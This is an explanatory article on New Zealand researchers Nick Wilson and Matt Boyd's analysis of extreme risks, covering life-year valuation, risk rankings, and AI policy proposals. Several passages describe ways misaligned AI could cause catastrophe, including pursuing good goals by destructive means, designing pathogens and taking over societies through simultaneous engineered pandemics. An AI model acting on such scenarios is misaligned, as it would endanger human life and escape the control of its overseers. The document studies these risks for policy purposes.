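# Nick Wilson on catastrophic and existential risk from AI: a public health researcher's view

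## Who Nick Wilson is, and how he counts the lives at risk

Nick Wilson is a public health physician and a research professor at the University of Otago in Wellington, New Zealand. Since 2015 he and Matt Boyd, a philosopher and health researcher who directs the company Adapt Research, have written about dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or end its future, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. They write mainly for governments, especially New Zealand's, and much of their work is about what a country should pay to make such a catastrophe less likely.

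Most of Wilson's research concerns more ordinary causes of death. He trained as a doctor, specialised in public health and moved into university work, where he has studied smoking, influenza and the economics of preventing chronic disease. According to an older University of Otago profile, he had more than 450 papers in the Medline database. Another early profile, the ITC Project's *Nick Wilson*, already lists disarmament and peace studies among his interests. He now co-directs the Public Health Communication Centre and edits its publication, *The Briefing*. His current University of Otago page gives his focus as preventing catastrophic risks and building resilience against them, "particularly severe pandemics and nuclear war". Resilience here means a society's ability to keep meeting basic needs during and after a shock. The examples do not include AI, which Wilson treats as one of a larger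 class of dangers. He came to that class through a question about whose lives count.

In 2014, Wilson gave a solo conference talk called *How much should public health workers consider future vs current lives?* The next year, Boyd and Wilson (2015) urged action on existential risks in *Policymakers should consider future as well as current lives*. The pair worked together on the 1918 influenza pandemic in 2016 and on AI policy in 2017. They explain their reasoning about value most fully in *Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2018), an article for the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly*. According to a note at the end of the article, Wilson conceived the idea and analysed the data, while Boyd searched the literature, wrote the manuscript and contributed the philosophy.

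### Prevention, priced by the year of life

A few terms recur throughout their work. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of crippling harm to people worldwide, which as a rule of thumb they take to mean the death of a tenth or more of humanity. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance through a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia. People could therefore live through an existential catastrophe. They call both kinds of risk together *extreme risks*. *Misaligned AI*, which they also call "unaligned", pursues goals that conflict with human wellbeing. The usual worry is about misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across most kinds of intellectual task.

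Public health deals largely in prevention, and nobody can name the people prevention saves. An intensive care unit rescues a particular patient, while clean water slightly lowers the death rate of a whole city, and the people it saves are *statistical lives*, known only as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* adds that the benefits of prevention often arrive years later, sometimes to future generations, so planners also have to decide whether health gained later is worth less than health gained now. Boyd and Wilson see existential risk as a harder case of the same problem. The beneficiaries may not exist yet, the catastrophe may never come, and if it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the spending worked.

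Health economists compare measures as different as a tobacco tax and a vaccine by counting *life-years*. A life-year is one year lived by one person. Economists often weight these years by the person's health to get quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. Then they calculate the cost per life-year or QALY gained. Wilson and four colleagues did this for salt reduction in *Health and Economic Impacts of Eight Different Dietary Salt Reduction Interventions* (2015). They estimated that a falling cap on the salt released to New Zealand's food market would gain 211,000 QALYs, while the dietary counselling already in use would gain 200. They judged value for money against a threshold of NZ$45,000 per QALY.

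That threshold is New Zealand's gross domestic product per person, which the World Health Organization had suggested as a rule of thumb. Kvizhinadze, Wilson and colleagues (2015) adopted it "for illustrative purposes" in *How much might a society spend on life-saving interventions at different ages*. The resulting value of NZ$45,000 for a year of life was a convention in Wilson's field rather than an empirical finding, and he and Boyd applied it to existential risk.

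### Four ways to value a future life

Salt reduction mostly helps people who are already alive. What should the same accounts do with somebody who will live in 2400? Boyd and Wilson split the problem into two choices. A society has to decide who counts, and it has to decide how steeply to discount. A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit or life-year counts as worth less than a present one. At 1%, a life-year a century away has 37% of the weight of one today; at 3% it has 5%. The two choices together give four positions:

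- **A.** All life-years count equally, whoever lives them and whenever.
- **B.** Only people alive now count, but all their remaining years count equally.
- **C.** Future people count, though for less than the living.
- **D.** Only people alive now count, and their nearest years count most.

In favour of discounting future lives, Boyd and Wilson point to the partiality most people accept in daily life. Few would condemn a woman who spent $100,000 on an operation for her sister, even though the money could have saved a thousand starving children. If we may owe less to strangers and people far away, perhaps we may also owe less to people in the future. Future people may also be far richer, with needs and technologies no one can guess.

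They object that a policy which predictably kills people in 300 years seems wrong whoever those people turn out to be. They also argue that if the far future may count for less simply because it is distant, then so may the distant past, which weakens the case for righting old wrongs. That result is uncomfortable in New Zealand, which still settles claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different kind of reason. He argues that people alive now need later generations to exist, because much of what they do, in science or culture, has a point only as part of projects that outlast any one life. Those projects would lose their meaning if the species were about to end. Boyd and Wilson call this the "human project" and place it under position A, although it can also appeal to someone who cares only about people alive now.

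Boyd and Wilson decline to choose among the four. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define the field, assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Boyd and Wilson reply that even if future lives matter, New Zealanders should test whether they matter equally, through citizen juries, surveys, interviews and hui (Māori assemblies). They insist that this include Māori views. In the meantime, they want policymakers to apply a moderate discount rate and assume a stable population, because calculations that assume an ever-growing population can lead to perverse conclusions.

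### What the 2018 sum comes to

Their worked example sits at position C. Boyd and Wilson assume a steady six million New Zealanders from 2040, look 1,000 years ahead and discount at 1%. That yields 70 million life-years for people already alive and 515 million for people not yet born, 585 million in all. They price each at NZ$45,000 and suppose a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming year:

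585,000,000 × NZ$45,000 × 0.001 ≈ NZ$26 billion

They conclude that New Zealand could rationally spend up to that much to eliminate the risk, and far less if other countries shared the cost. They add that 0.1% may be too low, since some published estimates of the risk over the whole century are 25% or more.

For a steady population, the discounted life-years add up to roughly the population divided by the discount rate, here six million divided by 0.01, or 600 million. Boyd and Wilson value each life-year at average income, so the sum worth spending is about the nation's yearly income multiplied by the yearly risk and divided by the discount rate. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a discount rate of 1%, that is a tenth of yearly national income. Extending the horizon beyond a few centuries hardly changes this, but the discount rate has a large effect. At 3%, the total falls to 186 million life-years,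 worth about NZ$8.4 billion on the same assumptions.

They call a 3% discount rate probably "unreasonably high". Yet *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (2017), which both men worked on, used 3% to study closing New Zealand's border against a pandemic. The two choices can be reconciled, because 3% is normal for health programmes that pay off within a lifetime, but over centuries it reduces the value of nearly all lives to almost nothing. Still, the large figure depends on a departure from their usual accounting.

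The choice among the four positions matters even more. With no discount, as position A requires, the total is close to six billion life-years and the sum is about NZ$270 billion. With only the 70 million life-years of people now alive, discounted at 1% as position D allows, the sum is about NZ$3.2 billion. Neither sum is in the article, but the first is more than 80 times the second, which is a good reason to settle the question of values before the Treasury calculates a figure.

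Boyd and Wilson call the 70 million 14% of the total, but 70 out of 585 is 12%. (Dividing by the 515 million gives 14%.) The slip is harmless, but the 70 million itself looks too low. It amounts to about 15 discounted years for each of the nearly five million New Zealanders of 2018. In a 2023 briefing for the Public Health Communication Centre, Wilson and four colleagues put the median citizen at 37, with perhaps half a century still to live. If everyone had 40 more years, discounted at 1%, the living would account for roughly 160 million life-years, worth about NZ$7 billion. The NZ$26 billion would stay the same, since the total population does not change, but the value counting only the living would more than double.

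The same fault probably explains the article's claim that life-years of the not-yet-born will dominate within ten years, which is wrong because most New Zealanders ten years from now will be people who are alive today. Boyd and Wilson use the claim to argue that a public that favours the living has a horizon of only about ten years and should worry first about whatever is most likely to happen in that time, perhaps nuclear war. They expect the risk from superintelligent AI to grow later. A horizon of three or four decades is closer to the truth, and it makes it much harder to justify leaving AI until later.

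The money could also be spent on other ways of improving health. *Can cost-effectiveness results be combined into a coherent league table* covers 21 New Zealand studies published between 2010 and 2017, with a median cost of NZ$5,080 per healthy year gained. Removing a 0.1% risk to 585 million life-years saves 585,000 of them in expectation, which would justify spending about NZ$3 billion at that price. A health minister who could still buy healthy years elsewhere at the same price should spend no more than that on removing the risk. Boyd and Wilson accept that all public spending has opportunity costs. They say that decisions must depend on the impact of a risk, its probability, the capacity to reduce it and the cost of doing so. Their calculation covers only impact and probability, and the probability is assumed. NZ$26 billion is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk completely,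 which nobody can offer to do.

### The 2022 ranking

Four years later, Wilson and Boyd (2022) tried a simpler count that leaves out future generations. *Climate Change*, which they presented at the World Congress of Bioethics in Basel, ranks risks by *annualised expected deaths*, the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. They took most of their probabilities from *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10% over the next hundred years. Dividing by 100 gives a yearly risk of 0.1%, the same figure the 2018 example used for existential threats in general. Multiplying that by eight billion people gives eight million deaths a year.

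| Risk | Probability over 100 years | Annualised expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 8,000,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 2,666,667 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| All natural disasters | certain, every year | 60,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| Large asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 80 |

Even if Ord overstated the danger from AI a hundredfold, it would still account for more expected deaths than all natural disasters combined. With eight billion lives at stake, the two would be equal if AI's probability were 0.075% per century.

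The 10% figure is Ord's judgement. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) trace it to a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to whether AI is an existential risk at all. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best way to produce such numbers. Wilson acknowledges this uncertainty, and the 2023 briefing from the Public Health Communication Centre calls Ord's overall estimate, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, "extremely uncertain". It adds that the estimate may be too low because of rapid progress in AI and rising nuclear tension.

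Spreading the risk evenly over a century is a lesser problem. Wilson and Boyd concede in a footnote that the yearly probability may rise or fall. A flat rate is almost certainly wrong for AI, because its abilities change from year to year, and a government that plans ten years ahead would want to know whether the rate is too high or too low.

Wilson and Boyd's serious error is to label Ord's figures as probabilities of *extinction* in a column heading, and so to multiply them by the whole human population. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which Wilson and Boyd define earlier in their slides to include unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep making the same mistake with Ord's one-in-six figure. The error doesn't matter very much for AI, which would still come out above natural disasters even if only one in a hundred of Ord's AI catastrophes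 killed everybody.

This matters a lot for climate change. Its 80,000 expected deaths exceed the 60,000 from natural disasters only if more than three quarters of the catastrophes behind Ord's figure would kill everyone. But Wilson and Boyd write that climate change seems "unlikely to directly threaten human extinction".

The ranking also leaves out non-existential disasters, which distorts it in the other direction. The 2023 briefing cites estimates of 0.3% to 3% a year for the chance of nuclear war. If such a war killed a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, the expected deaths would be 2.4 million a year even at 0.3%, thirty times the table's figure for nuclear war. At 3% they would be 24 million a year, three times the figure for AI. Many nuclear wars would kill fewer people, but a count of deaths among people alive today should include them, and AI might then no longer rank first.

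### Whose values are in the numbers?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize this field from the inside, having worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes where much of it developed. In their view, the dominant approach mixes the study of catastrophe with a moral outlook in which the goals are the greatest total wellbeing and a future beyond human biology, and the very long run takes priority over the present. Few people hold all of these views, yet they shape what the field counts as a disaster. On Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died out. Ord speaks more neutrally of humanity's "potential" and leaves its content to later reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to a potential before saying what it is.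 They would separate the study of extinction and mass death, on which most people can agree, from arguments about which futures are good, and they want the wider public to have a say in which risks are worth taking.

Boyd and Wilson had already granted much of this in 2018, when they refused to assume that future lives count equally and asked for public deliberation. Neither man needs to accept all of utilitarianism. In an online comment, Boyd favours Scheffler's human project over maximising total utility, because he thinks the survival of the whole has "emergent merit beyond the lives of the individuals". The public deliberation has not happened. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, published by Kerr, Boyd and Wilson in September 2025, reports a survey of more than 1,000 New Zealanders, of whom 66% wanted specific government plans for such risks. The reported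 findings cover plans and agencies, and do not show whether people hold A, B, C or D. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson again recommend citizens' assemblies, but even in a good assembly, living people would be voting on the worth of future people who could not take part.

In their 2022 argument, Wilson and Boyd conclude that protecting people alive now is reason enough to act, so nobody has to accept longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. This works as an argument about whose deaths to count, and it is the best part of their case, because even a finance minister with no interest in the far future can follow it. But the probabilities they use still depend on contested values. Ord's 10% is a judgement about the loss of humanity's potential, and part of it may be for futures in which billions of people go on living. To rank AI by deaths among people alive now, Wilson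 and Boyd need the probability that AI kills a stated number of them, but they use Ord's estimate instead.

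## What Boyd and Wilson say about AI, and what they ask of government

Wilson and Boyd's 2022 ranking puts misaligned AI first but doesn't explain how it would kill people. They had addressed that question earlier, in two articles for *Policy Quarterly*. The first, *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd and Wilson, 2017), describes four risks that New Zealand's main policy documents had not yet covered in detail. Most of the article is about people losing fair treatment, reliable information or their jobs, and a few paragraphs discuss human extinction.

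### Four risks in 2017

Boyd and Wilson begin with bias. An AI system that learns from human records also learns the prejudices in them, as Microsoft found when its Twitter chatbot began posting racist messages. New Zealand's government was already using its Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large database of linked official records, to predict which groups would need social assistance. A prediction that holds for a group can be wrong for one of its members. They also ask what happens once software is more reliable than the officials who use it. They quote a British government report which points out that people who question a system's advice may look reckless if their own decision turns out badly. Officials would then have good reason to follow the system's advice, and keeping a "human in the loop" would protect very few people.

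The next danger is that AI comes to dominate public discussion. Advertisers and propagandists already exploit known biases in human thinking. The security company Trend Micro estimated in 2017 that $200,000 would buy enough fake posts and news to start a street protest over an issue that did not exist. AI could do this more efficiently and tailor the message to each reader. Boyd and Wilson accept that attempts to control opinion may fail, but they think even failed attempts could have unpredictable effects.

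Their third risk, economic upheaval, is the closest to public health. If AI destroys jobs while raising profits, inequality will grow, and inequality is bad for health. New Zealanders might not be able to fill the new jobs, since an OECD report had found the country weak in mathematics. Even if people stay in charge of the machines, they may come to depend on systems they don't understand and lose their skills and meaningful work. The article mentions a basic income paid for by taxing robots as one possible remedy.

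The last of the four combines security with existential risk. Armies may make autonomous weapons hard to switch off, so that an enemy can't disable them, but then their owners can't easily stop them either. Boyd and Wilson describe three ways in which AI could threaten human survival:

- Somebody programs it to do something devastating.
- It chooses a destructive method of pursuing a benevolent goal.
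- It causes a disaster by accident, for example by designing a pathogen without knowing that it infects humans.

None of this requires a robot body. Through an internet connection, AI could interfere with power grids, food supply chains or quarantine systems.

Boyd and Wilson call the goals in the first two cases misaligned with those of humans. But an AI that a terrorist has programmed to kill is doing what its operator wants, and governments can reduce that danger by controlling who gets hold of powerful systems. AI that pursues a good goal by terrible means is dangerous whoever uses it, so controlling access would not be enough. They treat the two cases alike and give each only a few words. Their 2017 article also does not explain, step by step, how the harm would happen. Years later, in an online comment about a public debate on AI and extinction, Boyd complained that the people warning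 of the danger had left out the same explanation.

### Five requests to an "upbeat" government

Boyd and Wilson found New Zealand's government "strikingly upbeat about AI". The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment wanted to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI technologies" and to promote the country as a test bed for new technology. Boyd and Wilson objected that nobody knew whether a well-informed public would agree to this, and that official papers with so little detail on risk gave a false sense of security.

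Boyd and Wilson asked the government to fund research into AI's effects, including ethical and psychological ones, and to keep the public informed, perhaps through school lessons in digital ethics. They also asked it to produce clear policy recommendations and take a lead internationally. Their last request, which is more a hope than an action, was that it maintain a vision of New Zealand as an equal society whose citizens have a right to truthful information.

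Boyd and Wilson's most concrete proposal is international. They say New Zealand should support either a single global body on AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), or an "AI Club" like the climate clubs that the economist William Nordhaus has proposed. They don't say which they prefer. The IPCC assesses the evidence, but governments are free to ignore it. Members of Nordhaus's club would put tariffs on countries that stayed outside, so that no country could gain by leaving others to pay for cutting emissions. A panel might persuade governments that AI is dangerous, but it could not stop one of them from racing to develop it.

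None of the five actions Boyd and Wilson ask for deals specifically with human extinction. They say policy has to cover bias, media discourse, autonomy, economic chaos and security, but they don't list existential risk. A government that did everything they asked would have had a good policy on AI ethics but not much of a plan for a catastrophe.

### What was left in 2020

The second article, *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020), deals with catastrophe directly. By then the government had started work on several of the earlier risks. Statistics New Zealand had surveyed the algorithms that government agencies used and drafted a charter for them, and the Productivity Commission was studying automation and jobs. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, New Zealand had also helped launch the Christchurch Call, an international commitment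 to keep terrorist content off the internet. Boyd and Wilson saw six remaining risks without an adequate policy response.

The first is the erosion of democracy. People seldom change their minds, but propaganda can do damage without persuading anyone. Enough fake text and video can make it nearly impossible to tell who is speaking or what has happened, and political argument then breaks down. Boyd and Wilson also cite modelling studies which found that recommendation algorithms can keep a population from reaching shared beliefs.

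Totalitarianism could arrive gradually, as companies and governments make more use of facial recognition, emotion detection and the data that phone apps collect. People without privacy keep dissenting thoughts to themselves and find it harder to form activist groups or expose wrongdoing. Software can also detect when someone breaks a rule and punish them at once. Boyd and Wilson also cite Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, who warns that a regime with robots would no longer depend on soldiers willing to fire on protesters.

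Boyd and Wilson use a stock market crash to illustrate how AI could cause violence and conflict. In 2010 trading algorithms wiped 9% off the Dow Jones index in 30 minutes, though the market recovered most of its losses that afternoon. A similar "flash crash" among autonomous weapons, such as a large swarm of drones, could kill a great many people even if no one gave a wrong order. They also worry that cyberattacks on power stations or weapons systems could escalate into physical attacks.

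AI can also make older dangers worse. Software that predicts the structure of proteins is useful in medicine, but similar tools could help somebody design a pathogen. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that would survive a first strike. If AI could find them from satellite images and ocean sensors, a country might think it could attack without retaliation. Boyd has since suggested that many, perhaps most, of the ways AI could cause extinction involve another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war between great powers. He therefore wants some of the effort to go directly into addressing those dangers, in case work on AI safety fails. This overlap complicates the 2022 ranking, which has separate rows for AI and engineered pandemics, because a pandemic designed by a misaligned AI could belong in either.

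The fifth category is AGI, which could give one company or state an unassailable advantage over all others, or could pursue badly specified goals of its own. The sixth is risks nobody has thought of yet. Boyd and Wilson reason that researchers have already found so many ways for AI to fail that there are probably more. This is a fair argument for flexible policy, but it gives planners little other guidance.

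These six risks differ enormously in scale. Severe damage to a democracy would in itself fall far short of Boyd and Wilson's threshold for a global catastrophe. A totalitarian regime could count as an existential catastrophe, but only if it were more or less worldwide and permanent. Boyd and Wilson admit they don't know which of the AI risks matters most, and leave that for the government to find out.

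### Surveillance as a threat and a remedy

Boyd and Wilson warn against surveillance, but they also write that monitoring risks and eliminating serious threats might require "some degree of intrusive surveillance", for example of military AI and biotechnology. They call this ironic and say little more about it. The idea comes from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which some future discovery could threaten humanity unless states had much stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance.

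The two positions are compatible as long as the state watches only a few dangerous facilities, because inspecting a military laboratory or a large computing centre reveals very little about anybody's politics. But Boyd and Wilson's example of a vulnerable world is five scientists who tinker in a laboratory for a year, with machine learning and a device that turns digital files into biological material, and produce something catastrophic. To be sure of catching such a group, a state would have to watch every small laboratory and perhaps everyone able to set one up. That is close to the society Boyd and Wilson fear, in which everybody is under surveillance and nobody can "watch the watchers".

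As a safeguard, Boyd and Wilson say that all measures against AI risk must respect human rights. They don't say who would authorise the surveillance, who would oversee it or when it would end. A government should settle those questions before it takes up the suggestion, especially since they also say that power imbalances are easily entrenched.

### A specialist unit and $25 million

In their 2020 article, Boyd and Wilson recommend that New Zealand advocate international cooperation, build and fund the necessary public institutions, study the risks, mitigate them, and improve its long-term foresight. Studying the risks would mean estimating the probability and size of each, watching for signs that a scenario is coming true, and running table-top exercises to find gaps in the law. Mitigation could include certifying developers, banning machines from impersonating humans, and doing safety research.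 Boyd and Wilson want binding law because they don't think developers' own ethics policies are enough.

All this would depend on a new specialist unit, which they would place in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the foreign ministry or the business ministry. It would have some independence and a staff of AI engineers, experts in other dangerous technologies, historians, social scientists and ethicists. The unit was meant to fix a problem raised by Tom Barraclough, who co-wrote a New Zealand report on deepfakes and had complained that it was "not clear who is responsible in government for anticipating these issues".

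Boyd and Wilson suggest spending perhaps 0.01% of GDP, or about $25 million in the first year, on analysing AI and other catastrophic risks. They don't derive the percentage, saying only that it seems reasonable. Their 2018 calculation allowed NZ$26 billion for eliminating a 0.1% risk. The first-year budget is about a thousandth of that, so on the same assumptions the unit would be worth its first-year cost if it removed a thousandth of the risk. Even that reduction may be too much to expect with AI, since other countries build the most powerful systems. A unit in Wellington would have to work mainly through diplomacy or by preparing New Zealand for the consequences.

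In their 2020 article, Boyd and Wilson declare no competing interests but disclose that the AI Forum of New Zealand funded Boyd in 2019 for research and for writing its publications. That funding is relevant to their praise of the Forum's 2019 report, which they call the most comprehensive on AI in New Zealand to date. There is little sign that it softened their main argument. They had reported in 2017 that the Forum aimed to supply evidence against "AI doomsayers", but their 2020 article still discusses how AI could end civilisation.

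### When should a government start on AGI?

In 2020 Boyd and Wilson thought concerns about AGI were "not particularly pressing now". Yet the survey they cited, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. They asked policymakers to agree at least on when to start thinking about AGI, and on which signals would trigger earlier action.

Boyd and Wilson's own comparison with climate change suggests that this was too relaxed. To show how slowly governments deal with shared threats, they note that climate change was still far from solved 23 years after countries signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. If governments need as long to deal with AI, one facing an even chance of AGI within 20 years should already have started.

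A timetable is also only as reliable as the forecast behind it. In 2017 Boyd and Wilson cited the same survey for a looser estimate, that systems more capable than humans at most tasks would probably arrive within 20 to 30 years, which could mean as late as 2047. A finance ministry that wanted to wait could therefore plan for the later date.

Warning signals are the better half of Boyd and Wilson's request because they don't depend on a date, but the 2020 article doesn't include any. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a January 2026 meeting where American legislators and security researchers were still discussing which signs might indicate a transition to more general and autonomous AI.

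AI has changed a great deal since 2020, when the systems that worried Boyd and Wilson played strategy games, predicted protein structures and wrote text that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release in full. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warn that the most advanced AI can now find and exploit software weaknesses at "unprecedented speed and scale". If New Zealand had drawn up a list of signals in 2020, it would surely have included something like this. The survey's date of 2040 is now 14 years away, and AGI has become a pressing concern.

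### What others did with the advice

The clearest response to the 2017 article came from Sam Mulopulos, a former US Senate staffer on a policy fellowship in New Zealand. Mulopulos (2023), in *An Artificial Intelligence Agenda for New Zealand*, repeated four of the five recommendations and reported action on some of them. His examples are the AI Forum, a survey of AI by the Institute of Directors and a legal research project at the University of Otago. But Boyd and Wilson had mentioned all three in 2017 as already existing or under way, so these examples don't show that anyone followed the advice.

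Mulopulos found few specific policy recommendations and offered some from the United States, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and training for officials who buy AI systems. These would help a government use AI responsibly, but they have little to do with the catastrophes that Boyd and Wilson described in 2020.

Much of New Zealand's official work has been of the same kind. The algorithm charter, still a draft in 2019, became one of the first all-of-government guides to AI in the world, according to the Public Health Communication Centre. The New Zealand government's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023) gave agencies interim guidance on software that generates text or images. Members of Parliament formed a cross-party AI caucus the same year. In November 2023, the United States, China, Australia and others signed the Bletchley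 Declaration, agreeing that AI could do catastrophic harm. New Zealand did not sign at the time, according to Newshub's *New Zealanders warned they need 'transition plan'* (2023). A spokesperson said the government had been "unable to".

The government's July 2025 AI strategy, *Investing with Confidence*, favours light regulation under existing laws and aims mainly to get more businesses to use AI. Boyd and Wilson could fairly call it upbeat. The AI researcher Andrew Lensen wants mandatory human oversight and checks for bias. Lensen (2026) also thinks New Zealand could use the reputation it earned with the Christchurch Call to lead on safe AI, much as Boyd and Wilson had hoped nine years earlier.

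### Wilson on AI since 2022

Wilson has written little about ChatGPT or the use of AI in health care. His own Public Health Communication Centre published a briefing on the subject by Ali Knott, a professor of AI, and four colleagues, not including Wilson. Knott and colleagues explain that ChatGPT mostly learns to predict the next word, but people use it for quite different tasks, such as answering questions, so the usual tests of predictive software do not show how well it will perform those tasks. They want a public register of the government's algorithms, with regular reports on how well each one works.

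Wilson's own recent comments on AI are part of his work on catastrophes. Before the 2023 election, the centre asked the five parties in Parliament about long-term risks, including AI that escapes human control. According to Scoop's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*, one party mentioned pandemics and one mentioned cyberattacks. Only one clearly favoured considering a law like the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

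That American law, passed in 2022, required an assessment of six major threats, including AI. The research organisation RAND carried it out (RAND, 2024). Boyd and Wilson wrote a commentary on the assessment for the Adapt Research blog, calling it the first comprehensive assessment of these risks that the US government had required. Wilson also cites the assessment in a 2025 briefing as evidence that advances in AI and biotechnology have raised the risk of engineered pandemics.

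In their 2025 briefing, *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd criticise an official draft on New Zealand's long-term hazards for failing to deal adequately with AI catastrophes. They mention robot armies, cyberattacks and interference with the control of nuclear weapons. They also consider it plausible that AI could eventually take over human societies, for instance by creating several engineered pandemics at once. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson had treated AGI as something policymakers could schedule for later, but by 2025 Wilson and his co-authors wanted it in the government's plans, along with international treaties on AI.

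The government tabled the final document in February 2026. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, Boyd and Wilson (2026) called it a clear improvement on the draft, though it still covered only selected hazards. They don't always include AI among the global hazards they want planners to add. The abstract of their November 2025 article lists nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics, but not AI.

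## Who should be responsible for extreme risks

New Zealand can't control the AI systems that other countries build, so Boyd and Wilson also looked to the United Nations (UN). In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) examined how documents in the UN Digital Library discuss existential risks. They counted 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 were spread across AI, engineered organisms, supervolcanoes, all other dangers and existential risk in general.

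They conclude that the UN pays too little attention to most threats to human survival. They want member states to press urgently for action on AI, synthetic biology (the design of new organisms), geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) and supervolcanic eruptions. They cite the UN's existing work on nuclear war and near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that could hit the planet) as models.

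The number of mentions is weak evidence of how much attention the UN paid to each risk. The UN has dealt with nuclear weapons since 1946, and governments began to fear AI only decades later, so an archive that keeps everything will favour the older subject. The count also can't show how much attention nuclear war deserves, and it is a poor guide to what the UN has done. Asteroids account for at most some of those 30 mentions, yet Boyd and Wilson hold up the UN's work on them as an example to follow. The total is more informative than the percentage, because 97 mentions in such a large archive suggest that the UN seldom discussed the end of humanity in these terms, even when the subject was nuclear war.

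The UN has done more since then. In September 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report that discusses existential risk and the interests of future generations. Toby Ord contributed as an outside expert and urged international institutions to start addressing dangers even worse than Covid-19. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, all the new institutions in the report were only proposals to member states.

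The General Assembly went further on AI in August 2025, when it created an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is much like the IPCC for AI that Boyd and Wilson suggested in 2017, and governments can ignore its findings, as they can the IPCC's. Its remit excludes military AI, including the drone swarms and the tracking of nuclear submarines that worried them in 2020.

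In December 2024, a resolution from Ireland and New Zealand set up a UN scientific panel on nuclear war, which was already the best-covered danger. New Zealand had campaigned against that risk for decades, and the resolution shows that a small country can get a UN body started. Boyd and Wilson are asking New Zealand to use its influence in the same way on the other extreme risks.

### A disaster that experts had predicted

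In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) then asked who in their own government in Wellington should find and reduce extreme risks before they cause harm, which is what "anticipatory governance" means.

Boyd and Wilson's main example is Covid-19, which they call a "black elephant", a disaster that experts widely predict and everyone else ignores. They prefer this to "black swan", the term some people have used, which means a disaster that comes as a surprise. Scientists had warned about coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak, but New Zealand's pandemic plan dealt only with influenza. Its decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which Boyd and Wilson call the most effective measures the country eventually used. Both men had worked on the 2017 study of border closure, so the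 idea was available three years before the government needed it, but nobody was responsible for taking it up.

Boyd and Wilson describe seven problems and turn each into a requirement for a new body. It has to be *anticipatory*, because governments favour the near term and plan for the last disaster. Boyd and Wilson want governments to plan for pandemics of any kind, and for conditions such as blocked sunlight or a long power failure, whatever the cause. The body has to be *central*, because every department thinks its own risks are important and none can rank all the risks. It has to *coordinate*, because markets supply too little of any protection that benefits everybody, and few global laws deal with extreme risks.

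The body should also be *apolitical*, since short election cycles interfere with plans that take decades. It should be *transparent*, so that outsiders can find its mistakes, and *adaptive*, because technology changes quickly while institutions tend to defend old procedures. Finally, it should be *accountable*, because for many threats that cut across departments, no person or organisation has to answer for failure, and the future people who may suffer most cannot complain.

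Some of these requirements conflict. A body close enough to the prime minister to coordinate departments will find it hard to stay out of politics. The choice between the options depends mostly on whether it is worse for the body to be drawn into politics or to struggle to get departments to act.

### The secret register

New Zealand already has a national risk register, which grew out of work in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It apparently covers 42 risks, from natural hazards to economic crises, but in 2021 the public could not read it. After the Christchurch mosque attacks, officials released part of the terrorism profile in response to a media request. It rated the threat after the attacks as "very high", but Boyd and Wilson could not tell what the earlier rating had been. Outsiders also could not check how well the register dealt with AI.

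Boyd and Wilson accept that the government should keep some details secret, such as weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They want the rest of the register to be public, because a government that publishes a risk has to reduce it or admit that it accepts it. Many New Zealanders seem to want more openness too. Ipsos' *2024 National Risks Public Survey National Security Threats Key Findings Summary* (2024) reports that only 20% thought the security agencies shared enough information with the public, and 62% wanted more information about national security threats.

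Publication alone would not solve the problem. Britain's register was public, but in 2021 Boyd and Wilson found that it covered nuclear attack without mentioning nuclear winter, the cold and crop failure that could follow when smoke blocks sunlight, and that it mentioned AI once, in passing. Risk registers usually rely on historical data, which is of little use for assessing a disaster that has never happened. Boyd and Wilson think these registers may therefore omit almost all of the risk.

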